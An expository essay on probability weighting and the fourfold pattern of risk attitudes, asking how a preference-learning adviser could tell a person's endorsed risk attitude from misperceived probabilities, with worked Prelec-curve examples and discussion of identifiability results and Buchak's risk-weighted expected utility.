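# Telling endorsed risk attitudes from misperceived probabilities in people's choices

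## What are the two readings of probability weighting?

Probability weighting is most people's tendency to choose between gambles as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. It is a central part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Economists have since measured it in dozens of countries, but they agree less about how to interpret it. A person who pays much more than the expected value of a bet that is unlikely to win may care about risk in a way that makes the bet worth the money, or may not have grasped how unlikely it is to win. The difference matters to a preference learner, which is a system that infers what a person wants from choices or answers in order to advise or act for that person. The system has to decide whether to carry the pattern into its advice or remove it.

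Suppose someone values a 5% chance of winning $100 at $13.00 and a 95% chance of winning $100 at $86.50. These amounts are certainty equivalents, the sure sums that the person values as much as the gambles. The natural benchmark is expected value, the average payout over many plays, calculated by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. The expected values here are $5 and $95, so this person values the long shot at $8.00 more than its expected value and the near-certainty at $8.50 less.

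### From expected value to decision weights

Expected utility theory, long the standard account of choice under risk, replaces each dollar amount x with its utility u(x), which measures how much the person values having it. A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is then worth p·u(x), where p is the stated probability, unadjusted. If the second $50 matters less to someone than the first, u flattens as x grows and the person turns down fair bets.

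A utility curve could produce both prices in the example only if it had a contrived shape, nearly flat up to $13, steep from there to $86.50, and nearly flat again above that. Such a curve would not fit other prizes, because certainty equivalents grow roughly in proportion to the prize. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, reported median certainty equivalents of $21, $36 and $76 for an even chance of winning $50, $100 and $200, respectively. Under expected utility, strict proportionality requires a power function, u(x) = x^r. Solving for r gives about 1.47 from the long shot and about 0.35 from the near-certainty, so the same person would have to be risk-seeking in the first case and quite risk-averse in the second.

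Rank-dependent theories let the probabilities bend instead. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, with neither a loss, the value is

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y),

where w is the probability weighting function, the curve giving the weight that a probability p appears to receive in observed choices. The person gets at least y for sure, and w(p) is the weight on the chance of doing better. With more than two prizes, the theory ranks them and applies w to the probability of doing at least as well as each one; the weight on a single prize is the difference between neighbouring values. The detour through ranks has a purpose. Take a lottery with twenty equally likely prizes, all between $99 and $100. If each 5% chance separately received a weight of 0.13, the weights would add up to 2.6 and the lottery would seem worth more than $250, though it can never pay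 more than $100. Ranking forces the weights to sum to one.

Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. The opposite special case keeps utility linear, so each extra dollar adds the same utility, and w captures the whole attitude to risk. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2018) treats both as members of the rank-dependent family. Menahem Yaari proposed the linear-utility version as the dual theory. Linear utility is a reasonable simplification for stakes of $100, and it makes w easy to read from choices because the certainty equivalent of a chance p at $100 is 100·w(p) dollars. The example therefore gives w(0.05) = 0.130 and w(0.95) = 0.865.

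A formula with a single adjustable number produces both. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived from axioms about choice the curve

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

The calculation here uses α = 0.65, the value Prelec used to plot the curve's behaviour at very small probabilities. For the long shot, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, which raised to the power 0.65 is 2.040, so the weight is exp(−2.040) = 0.130. For the near-certainty, −ln 0.95 is 0.0513, which raised to the same power is 0.145, so the weight is exp(−0.145) = 0.865.

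The curve has the usual inverse-S shape, above p for small probabilities, below p for large ones and flat in between. It crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of α, and its slope there equals α. At α = 1 it becomes the straight line of expected utility, and as α approaches zero it approaches a step function that distinguishes only between impossible, possible and certain outcomes. For the person in the example, raising the chance of $100 from zero to 5% is worth $13.00 and raising it from 95% to certainty is worth $13.50, but raising it from 50% to 55% is worth only about $3.40 because the curve is flat in the middle.

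### The fourfold pattern

The prices people actually put on gambles look much like this. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts over three sessions. The table compares the students' median certainty equivalents for gambles for $100 with Prelec's curve.

| Chance | Expected value of a gain | Prelec curve, α = 0.65 | Median for winning $100 | Median for losing $100 |
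|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $13.0 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $29.0 | $25 | −$23.5 |
| 50% | $50 | $45.5 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $64.1 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $86.5 | $78 | −$84 |

The corners of the table make up what Tversky and Kahneman named the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain, as with lottery tickets, and avoid it when a gain is likely. They do the opposite with losses. The students would pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, much as people buy insurance, but they would rather face a 95% chance of the same loss than accept a sure loss of $90. One curve accounts for all four corners, because overweighting small probabilities makes unlikely gains more attractive and unlikely losses more frightening, while underweighting large probabilities makes likely gains less attractive and likely losses less frightening.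 The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. One student showed the reverse at low probabilities, taking the risky side in only 16% of the choices involving gains and in 80% of those involving losses.

The students' prices for gains are also lower than those in the Prelec column at every probability except 5%. Some of that gap may come from curved utility, but fitting the rest requires a second parameter in the weighting function.

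### Slope and elevation

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), argued that two psychologically different things determine the curve. Its slope reflects how well a person discriminates between probabilities; a low slope is likelihood insensitivity, too small a response to changes in probability. Its elevation, the overall height, reflects how attractive the person finds gambling on chances at all, and researchers usually read it as optimism or pessimism. A common formula keeps them apart:

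w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where γ sets the slope and δ the elevation. Someone with γ = 0.65 and δ = 1 values chances of 5%, 50% and 95% at $100 at about $12.90, $50 and $87.10. That is pure insensitivity. Someone with γ = 1 and δ = 0.5 values them at about $2.60, $33.30 and $90.50. This second person responds fully to every change in the odds and is simply gloomy about all of them.

Slope can reflect taste and elevation can reflect error, although their labels suggest the reverse. A person might have reasons for caring most about the step from possible to certain, which lowers the slope in the middle. A person might also be gloomy, which affects elevation, because they falsely believe that the odds are never as good as advertised.

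### An attitude, a misperception or a botched sum

The curve combines two quantities. The perceived probability, π(p), is the probability a person acts on after reading, sampling or remembering p. The risk function, r, gives the weight the person would, on reflection, want to put on a correctly understood probability.

On the attitude reading, the person in the example knows that 5% means one time in twenty and wants that chance to count for 0.13, so the bend is all in r. One motive is fear of disappointment. Fehr-Duda and Epper note in a 2012 review that people with this fear will have preferences that depend on probability, and will choose a smaller certain amount over a larger one they might not get. Losing after a 95% chance of winning hurts in a way that losing after a 5% chance does not, and an adviser who ignores the hurt has left out part of the outcome. Hope can similarly lead people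 to give extra weight to small chances of winning, if holding the ticket is itself worth something. Some philosophers go further and defend weighting by rank as rational in its own right, as Lara Buchak does with risk-weighted expected utility.

On the misperception reading, the person would want a 5% chance to count for 0.05 but perceives it as something like 13%. The nonlinearity is entirely in π. It is a mistake, like misreading a price tag, and the person would not want an adviser to preserve it.

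Everyday intuitions about the pattern tend to support both readings. Prelec observes that a person may prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, and yet prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. He writes that this "contradicts expected utility but not common sense", since certainty is very different from a coin toss while one and two in a million hardly differ. But two in a million is twice one in a million. Treating them as nearly the same could be a sensible choice to ignore a tiny difference, or it could be a failure to grasp small numbers that feels like common sense to the person making it.

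In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished overestimating a probability, which is a mistaken belief about how likely something is, from overweighting it, which is a property of choices. In their experiments they stated the probabilities and assumed that people adopted the stated numbers, so any bend in the weighting function had to be overweighting. But people do overestimate probabilities too. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events and the contingent recency effect* describes an experiment by Ido Erev and Thomas Wallsten, who asked people how likely an icon on a screen was to get safely past a sliding door that kept opening and closing. People overestimated small probabilities of both success and failure. People can even overestimate a rare event when asked about it and underweight it when they choose.

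The weakness of the 1979 distinction is its assumption that people adopt the probability they read. Someone who is told "5%" can repeat that number but may still use a different probability when choosing. Choices alone can't show whether this has happened, because they reveal only r and π combined.

A third possibility is that r and π are both straight. The person understands the 5% and wants it to count for 0.05, but combines it badly with the $100. Few people multiply when they price a gamble. They may start from a middling amount and adjust it by feel, and if they adjust too little, they will overprice long shots and underprice near-certainties. Tversky and Kahneman's screen displayed each gamble's expected value beside it, and the fourfold pattern appeared anyway. That counts against a simple arithmetic error, though less than it might seem to, because the number helps only people who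 see why it is relevant.

The endorsed weighting is the part of w(p) that a person would keep once the probabilities and their consequences are clear. On the attitude reading, this is the whole curve. If the curve bends because the person misperceives the probabilities or combines them badly, the endorsed weighting is the straight line. The remedy for misperception is a clearer display of the odds, while the remedy for bad combination is help with the calculation. The bend could also come from a mixture of attitude, misperception and bad combination.

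### How common is the pattern?

The evidence that the average person has an inverse-S curve when choosing from stated probabilities is about as good as evidence in this field gets. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering some 52,000 people in 69 countries. The mean sensitivity parameter was 0.68, where 1 would be a full response to probability. The papers fitted different formulas, so this is not strictly an estimate of Prelec's α, but it is close to the 0.65 in the example. Mean elevation was 0.98, with an interval that includes 1. So people tend to be insensitive to probability, but there is little sign of general optimism or pessimism. *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) found that risk attitudes varied with the likelihood of the outcome in all 30 countries studied.

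In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) sorted the participants in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one into types. About 80% departed clearly from linear weighting. The other 20% behaved essentially as if they were maximising expected value, so a preference learner has almost nothing to explain in that group's choices. People also differ in elevation. In *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, Richard (2022) analysed the high-stakes choices of 139 people and found that elevation accounted for most of the variation in their risk attitudes.

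Some studies find no inverse-S, and a few find the opposite, a curve too steep in the middle. Imai and colleagues regard most of these results as noise, because the estimates are imprecise outliers and the pooled model adjusts all of them to a sensitivity below 1. They put the probability that a similar future study would find insensitivity at 99.2%. However, lists in which the sure amount changes from row to row yield flatter curves than lists in which the probabilities change, and a fair share of the latter yield over-sensitivity. An attitude that a person would defend ought not to depend on the layout of a questionnaire, so this is some evidence against the pure attitude reading. The evidence is not yet strong, because studies using different lists may differ in other ways too, as Imai and colleagues warn, and the study characteristics they recorded explain only about a fifth of the variation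 in sensitivity.

### What an adviser would do

Suppose the person in the example is offered a 5% chance of $100 for $12. An adviser who respects the pattern values the ticket at $13 and buys it, while an adviser who corrects the pattern values it at $5 and declines. If the same curve governs losses, the first adviser would also pay a $12 premium to insure against a 5% chance of losing $100, and the second would not. Only the second would buy a 95% chance of $100 for $90. If the first adviser bought a hundred of the $12 tickets, they would cost $1,200 and return $500 on average.

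If the person would pay $8 above expected value for the long shot partly because they endorse the risk and partly because they misjudge the odds, the adviser's decision depends on the price. Buying at $12 is right only if the person would endorse at least seven-eighths of that $8, while at $6 one-eighth is enough. At $12, buying for someone who had merely misjudged the odds wastes $7, and refusing someone who fully endorsed the risk forgoes a ticket worth $1 more to them than its price. At $6, the corresponding losses are $1 and $7.

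## Why can choices alone not separate them?

To choose well between the $12 ticket and the $6 ticket, the adviser has to know how much of the person's extra $8 comes from the risk function r and how much from the perceived probability π. From a gamble with two outcomes, a preference learner observes only the combination, in which r acts on π(p):

w(p) = r(π(p)).

Even a perfect record of w, with a price for every probability from 0 to 1, would not let the learner separate r from π. The learner could pick any perception curve π that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and still find a risk function r that fits the record. For each perceived probability q, it would look up the stated probability that the person takes to be q and set r(q) equal to the weight observed there. More choices of the same kind would make the record of w more precise but would not narrow the options for r and π. *Distinguishing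 Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) reaches the same conclusion about insurance and betting. It shows that probability weighting and misperceived risk are "indistinguishable" when a single event either happens or doesn't, and always makes the person worse off (or always better off).

### Three people who would all pay $13

Prelec's curve makes the problem easy to see, because two such curves combine into another one. Suppose perception follows a Prelec curve with exponent a, and the risk function follows one with exponent b. Perception turns −ln p into (−ln p)^a, and the risk function raises that to the power b, so

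r(π(p)) = exp(−((−ln p)^a)^b) = exp(−(−ln p)^(ab)).

The exponents multiply, so an observed α of 0.65 determines only the product of a and b. The table shows three pairs of values with that product, for a 5% chance of $100 and linear utility.

| Account | Perception, a | Risk function, b | 5% perceived as | Price paid | Price endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attitude | 1 | 0.65 | 5.0% | $13.0 | $13.0 |
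| All misperception | 0.65 | 1 | 13.0% | $13.0 | $5.0 |
| Equal parts | 0.806 | 0.806 | 8.9% | $13.0 | $8.9 |

The endorsed price is 100·r(0.05) dollars, which applies the person's own risk function to the true 5%. In the equal-parts case, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, 2.996 raised to the power 0.806 is 2.422, and exp(−2.422) is 0.089, so the endorsed price is about $8.90. When choosing, this person applies the same transformation twice, first misperceiving 5% as 8.9% and then giving 8.9% a weight of 0.130.

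These three people would choose identically between any two-outcome gambles, so a learner that only had to predict their choices could treat them as one person. An adviser can't, because at $12 it should buy the ticket only for the person whose curve is entirely risk attitude, while at $6 it should also buy it for the person whose curve is half misperception.

In the range from $5 to $13, the upper limit holds only if perception never exaggerates the differences between probabilities, and the lower limit holds only if the person's attitude never does. For example, exponents of 1.3 for perception and 0.5 for the risk function also multiply to 0.65, but they describe someone who takes 5% to be about 1.6% and cares so much about small chances that they would endorse paying $17.70. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) considers a similar problem in which the direction of the bias is known.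 People who can fall back on an alternative when a gamble turns out badly look less risk-averse than they are, so their choices put a lower limit on their true risk aversion, though they reveal nothing about the alternatives.

### A second format gives only a ratio

Showing the same gambles in another way seems a promising way out, and it does help a little. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, where logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)). With neutral elevation, the two-parameter curve from the previous section becomes a straight line through the origin:

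logit w = γ logit p.

Slopes multiply here as Prelec's exponents do, so γ is the slope of perception times the slope of the risk function. Suppose an experimenter first states the probabilities as percentages and then shows them as pictures, such as a grid of 100 squares with some coloured in. The observed slope is 0.6 with percentages and 0.8 with pictures, so the price of the 5% ticket falls from $14.6 to $8.7. If the person's attitude to risk is the same both times, the slope of the risk function cancels when the learner divides one observed slope by the other, so the slope of perception with percentages must be 0.6/0.8, or three-quarters, of its slope with pictures.

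That still doesn't show how accurately people read either format. If people read the pictures accurately, the risk function has a slope of 0.8 and the endorsed price is $8.7. If pictures flatten perception to a slope of 0.9, the risk function has a slope of 0.89 and the endorsed price is $6.8. If they flatten it to 0.8, the whole bend is misperception and the endorsed price is $5.0. The learner could even keep assuming that people read percentages perfectly, if it accepted that pictures make them exaggerate differences by a third. A third format wouldn't help, because it would add another unknown slope of perception along with another observed slope.

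Perception and the risk function are even harder to separate if each has its own slope and elevation, because the fitted curve gives only two numbers from which to estimate four unknowns.

The learner needs some point at which it knows what the person perceives. This could come from a format that people read accurately, or from a separate measure of perception, such as asking people what percentage a picture shows. If such a measure put the slope of perception for percentages at 0.75, the learner could divide 0.6 by 0.75 to get 0.8 for the risk function. But this works only if people act on the probability they report, and the sliding-door experiment, where people overestimated rare events in their reports, gives some reason to doubt that they do.

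Economists who want to separate beliefs from tastes usually use stated probabilities as their reference point. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) builds test gambles from known probabilities of a best and a worst outcome, and uses choices between these and other options to recover how a person's beliefs vary. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) recovers utilities from lotteries with stated probabilities. Both methods assume that people perceive stated probabilities correctly. That is reasonable for studying beliefs about the weather or the stock market, but it means the methods can't test whether people perceive a stated 5% as 5%.

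The stability of r is also an assumption, since pictures might make a loss more vivid and so change how much the person minds the risk. Work on ambiguity, where people don't know the odds, needs a comparable condition. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) recovers both perception and attitude from choices, but only under added axioms. One of these axioms is that a person's attitude to ambiguity stays the same however good or bad the prospects are overall.

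### Noise can bend a straight curve

The argument so far assumes that the person chooses consistently. But people often answer differently when the same question comes up twice, and this can produce an inverse-S pattern even in someone whose probability weighting is linear on average.

Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulated an expected-utility maximiser with linear utility, who should be indifferent between a gamble and its expected value, and added two kinds of noise. Preference noise varies the person's Prelec exponent from one choice to the next, drawing it uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 1. Response noise causes mistakes in responding, more often when the options are close in value. The simulated person usually chooses a 1% chance of $10 over a sure ten cents, but usually takes a sure $9.90 over a 99% chance of $10.

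The ends of the range show why. With an exponent of 0.5, the 1% chance is worth $1.17, which is $1.07 more than the sure amount. With an exponent of 1.5, it is worth almost nothing, but its value can't fall below zero, so it is only ten cents short of the sure amount. Under the response rule that Bhatia and Loomes used, the person would gamble about 74% of the time with the lower exponent and 48% with the higher one. Someone who had each exponent half the time would gamble 61% of the time. The 99% chance can't be worth more than the $10 prize, and the same calculation gives 41%. With only one of the two kinds of noise, both figures would be 50%.

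The effect can reverse the apparent direction of the bend. When the average exponent was slightly above 1, up to about 1.15, the simulated person underweighted small probabilities on average but chose as if overweighting them. Bhatia and Loomes also fitted a model with only response noise to choices that contained both kinds of noise, and the estimated exponent was too low at every true value they tried. A model with the right noise recovered the true values well, but they acknowledge that choice data alone cannot currently show which noise model is right. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) proves a related limit. Random choices reveal the full distribution of a person's shifting preferences if these all belong to a narrow family, in which the only departure from expected utility is an aversion to disappointment. In a wider family, different distributions can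 produce the same choices.

Bhatia and Loomes describe their simulations as a kind of existence proof, which leaves open how much of the real pattern comes from noise. The simulations assume a lot of it, with an exponent that ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Their result also concerns the average of a person's fluctuating preferences, which need not be what the person would endorse. Someone whose exponent averages 1 might settle on 0.8 after thinking about it.

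### The problem is general

The difficulty extends beyond gambles. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes every bias and false belief. For the lottery ticket, r belongs to the reward function and π to the planner. The paper's first theorem is that for any reward function and any pattern of behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

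Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, already had a milder version of this problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, even when the learner knows how the person plans, the reward function can be changed in certain ways that depend on the person's situation without changing the behaviour. Observing the person in a range of environments can remove much of that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not necessarily remove the ambiguity caused by unknown irrationality, however many environments the learner sees.

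Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and some absurd explanations are about as short as any. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner gives a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and reliably fails to get it. This is hardly longer than the sensible explanation. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation.

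The argument about simplicity is weaker than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, and a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate a complicated person's behaviour. But simplicity would not help with the lottery ticket, because the all-attitude and all-misperception accounts use the same number, 0.65, and differ only in whether it describes the person's attitude or their misperception. A preference for simplicity would also count against a mixture of the two, which may well be the truth.

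Later work has looked for plausible assumptions that are still strong enough to be useful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to learn the planner itself. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then added either some tasks with known rewards or a starting guess that the person is close to rational. They tested this on simulated agents crossing a grid, some of which were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Acting on the inferred rewards earned, on average, 89.5% of the maximum with known-reward tasks and 86.4% with the near-rational start. Learners that assumed noisy or perfect rationality earned 79.7% and 67.0%. Without the near-rational start or any known rewards, the figure fell to 2.6%. The neural network also did worse than a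 correct model when one was available. For a perfectly rational agent, exact planning earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planner.

A task with known rewards would also serve as an anchor for gambles. The assumption of near-rationality is harder to apply to them. If the modeller allows an endorsed risk function to be curved, the all-attitude person is perfectly rational, and a learner that starts by assuming rationality will arrive at $13. If the modeller counts only maximizing expected value as rational, the same learner will start from $5. In both cases, the modeller's definition of rationality largely determines the answer before the learner has data on any choices.

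Irrationality can make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever they want, so the move reveals nothing about their goals. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that models the optimism can infer which reward the person prefers. Similarly, a learner given the exact π could undo it and recover r.

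Knowing π approximately may be less useful than it sounds. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of behaviour, any error about the probabilities a person acts on, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. That is the worst case over all possible reward functions, and the effect is much smaller for the lottery ticket. If the true exponent of perception is 0.806 and the learner believes it is 0.85, the learner infers an endorsed price of $9.9 instead of $8.9.

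### What could break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would have to know what each part of the reasoning stood for. With a human Alice, it would be easier to watch what she does when she already knows Bob's hand, because her belief is then fixed and only what she wants is unknown.

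We can learn more from choices among gambles with more than two outcomes. Suppose events A and B each have a 5% chance, cannot both happen, and pay different prizes. Under rank-dependent weighting with α = 0.65, an extra dollar on A's prize is worth 13 cents if A pays the larger prize. If A pays the smaller prize, the extra dollar is worth only about 5 cents, because A's weight is then w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 0.179 − 0.130. Someone who has no special attitude to risk but mistakes each 5% for 13% would pay 13 cents in both cases.

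Barseghyan and colleagues applied this idea to 5,000 simulated insurance customers, each choosing a deductible for two kinds of loss. Rank-dependent weighting pushed customers towards equal deductibles, because the larger deductible gets extra weight, and the correlation between a customer's two choices was 0.70. The correlation was 0.05 for customers who misperceived probabilities, and it did not rise when the misperception model was refitted to the rank-dependent group's choices. The test works only if misperceptions, unlike attitudes, do not depend on an outcome's rank. A person who reads a gamble as "a 10% chance of at least $90" could misperceive that combined chance, and the error would then depend on rank too. Real customers may also pick equal deductibles because it is easier.

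An experimenter can also fix the sure amount and ask what probability would make the gamble equally good, rather than asking for the sure amount that matches a gamble. A stable attitude should give the same curve both ways. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people who find it hard to compare gambles with sure amounts and therefore give answers too close to the middle of the scale. The model generates the usual inverse-S curve when people state sure amounts and the reverse when they state probabilities. A reversal like this in real answers would be hard to defend as an attitude, but agreement between the two methods would not rule out a misperception that affected both equally.

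Measuring people's understanding of probability and finance can also help. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues conclude that the inverse-S choices they measured reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or finance. That inference is sound only if people who understand probability in general also perceive it correctly when they choose.

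Each kind of extra data needs an assumption of its own:

| Extra data | Assumption needed to separate r from π |
|---|---|
| The same gambles in several formats | The format does not change r, and people read at least one format accurately |
| Reports of perceived probability | People act on the probabilities they report |
| Gambles with three or more outcomes | Attitudes depend on the ranking of outcomes and misperceptions do not |
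| Prices and matched probabilities for the same gambles | An endorsed attitude stays the same when the question changes |
| Repeated choices | The learner has the right model of noise |
| Riskless payments laid out like gambles | People make the same errors with them as with real gambles |
| Sampled outcomes in place of stated odds | Sampling does not change r, and the learner knows what each person saw |
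| Tests of numeracy | Skill with numbers affects π and not r |
| Outcomes that arouse strong feelings | The learner can tell a feeling that is part of the outcome from one that distorts its probability |
| Choices reconsidered after an explanation | The explanation corrects errors without pressing the person towards an answer |

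## Which shapes of weighting could a person defend?

Collecting any of this extra data takes effort, and the learner already has a fitted curve. If people could defend only some shapes of curve, the shape alone would help to separate r from π. The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out in detail how a rational person might give a probability a weight different from the probability itself.

### Buchak's risk function

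Suppose a gamble pays a better outcome x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise. In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, it is worth

u(y) + r(p)·[u(x) − u(y)].

Algebraically, this is the rank-dependent formula with r in place of w. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak gives a reason for r to be nonlinear. She argues that people can know how much they value each outcome and how likely it is, and still have to decide how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance of something better. The risk function r represents that decision. It measures "how an agent structures the realization of his aims", which is neither a belief nor a desire.

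The formula also allows a different interpretation. The economist John Quiggin had already published it as a description of behaviour. According to Buchak (2017), *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Quiggin took the weights to be optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that differ from the known probabilities. So a curve that Buchak would read as a considered attitude could be a mistake on Quiggin's reading.

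Buchak also proves that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function and a single risk function, r. This is consistent with the previous section because the theorem requires the person's probabilities to add up to one. If someone takes each of twenty equally likely outcomes to have a 13% chance, their probabilities add up to 260%. If their choices satisfy the axioms anyway, the theorem assigns the whole bend in their weighting to r.

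Buchak places only loose formal limits on the risk function r. It must be 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. She may also require it to rise strictly and without jumps. Prelec's inverse-S meets all of these conditions, so a person who has it is at least coherent. But Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. A woman who never drives anywhere because she might have an accident is coherent, yet most people would think she gives too much importance to the worst case. Buchak thinks the range of reasonable attitudes is wide and has no sharp boundary.

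The shapes she names and illustrates are convex (cautious), concave (venturesome) and straight. In *Taking Risks*, she discusses the inverse-S when she asks which attitude to risk should guide social policy. She notes that basing policy on typical attitudes would give extra weight to both the worst-off and the best-off people. She thinks someone might defend this, though she prefers the most cautious attitude within reason. Her discussion treats the inverse-S as an attitude people really have, but leaves open whether it is reasonable for their own gambles.

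### Steady caution and the inverse-S

Buchak usually illustrates caution with r(p) = p². The table compares this function with the curve of the person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket, again assuming linear utility.

| Chance of $100 | Neutral, r = p | Cautious, r = p² | Inverse-S, α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $0.01 | $6.73 |
| 5% | $5 | $0.25 | $13.00 |
| 50% | $50 | $25.00 | $45.50 |
| 95% | $95 | $90.25 | $86.50 |
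| 99% | $99 | $98.01 | $95.10 |

For the cautious person, each extra percentage point is worth more than the one before. The first is worth a cent, the step from 50% to 51% about a dollar, and the last step to certainty $1.99. Wanting to be sure of things is reason enough for the whole curve, because to this person another point matters more the closer the prize is to certain.

The same three steps are worth $6.73, $0.67 and $4.90 to the person with inverse-S weighting, who therefore needs one reason for valuing the first point so highly and another for the last. When the chance is above about 87%, this person also pays more for certainty than the cautious person does.

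The difference can matter a great deal for long shots. In Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), a man chooses between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, but it is worth 3.10 with r(p) = p² and 3.77 with the inverse-S, so he would take the stable job under either curve. To make him join the start-up, the utility of the 1% outcome would have to rise above about 10.4 with the inverse-S and above 9,000 with r(p) = p².

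The best-known evidence in favour of a bent r does not favour either shape. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak presents this pattern, the Allais paradox, as one that calls for a convex r. The condition she derives is weaker:

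r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99).

The Allais choices require the step from 10% to 11% to count for less than the step from 99% to certainty. The first step counts for 0.002 and the second for 0.020 under r(p) = p², compared with 0.009 and 0.049 under the inverse-S. A person with either weighting could therefore make the Allais choices, given a suitable utility curve.

### The case for caring about both extremes

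The best defence of the inverse-S is that people can reasonably care about both how badly and how well things might turn out. The psychologist Lola Lopes called these concerns security and potential. Lopes, in *Between Hope and Fear*, built a theory of risky choice around such motives. It is easy to put the idea into numbers. Suppose someone values a gamble at

0.82 × average payout + 0.09 × best payout + 0.09 × worst payout.

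A 5% chance of $100 is then worth $4.10 + $9, or $13.10, and a 95% chance is worth $86.90. The person in the running example gave almost exactly these prices, and can now explain them without mentioning misperception: "I mostly go by the average, but I give something extra to the best and worst that could happen." The rule works the same way for losses, so this explanation covers all four corners of the fourfold pattern.

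The flat middle of the curve also makes more sense, because the weights have to add up to one and any extra weight the person gives the extremes must come from the outcomes in between.

This defence does not extend to giving all the weight to the extremes. In that case r would be flat everywhere between 0 and 1, and improving a middling outcome would make no difference to the value of a gamble. Easwaran (2026) recounts in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak objects to such a rule because some possible benefits count for nothing under it. Easwaran constructs a risk function that avoids this problem. It rises everywhere but becomes infinitely steep at both ends, with infinite weight on the best and worst outcomes. However, the resulting rule cannot rank two options when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome, as in every decision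 about whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Finite weights are hard to defend when the chances are very small. The person who adds 9% of the best payout would pay $9 for a one-in-a-million chance of $100, which few people would defend. Prelec's curve gives a more believable price of about 40 cents, but that is still some 4,000 times the expected value. Someone who defends that curve by citing the appeal of the $100 has to explain why the prize appeals to them less as it becomes less likely, and why its appeal falls so slowly. They might well endorse only part of the curve, standing by their price for the 5% ticket but giving up their price for the one-in-a-million ticket.

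McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) give a different account of potential in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They asked 2,102 people online to value gambles with 20 combinations of probabilities. Some of the gambles mixed a sure payment with a riskier bet that had a higher average payout. For example, mixing a sure $27 with a 90% chance of $35 can give a 9% chance of $35, a 90% chance of $27 and a 1% chance of nothing. Across much of the range, participants on average preferred the mixture to both the sure payment and the bet, and this preference was stronger when the bet was less likely to pay. Most leading models predict that people will be indifferent to such mixtures or dislike them.

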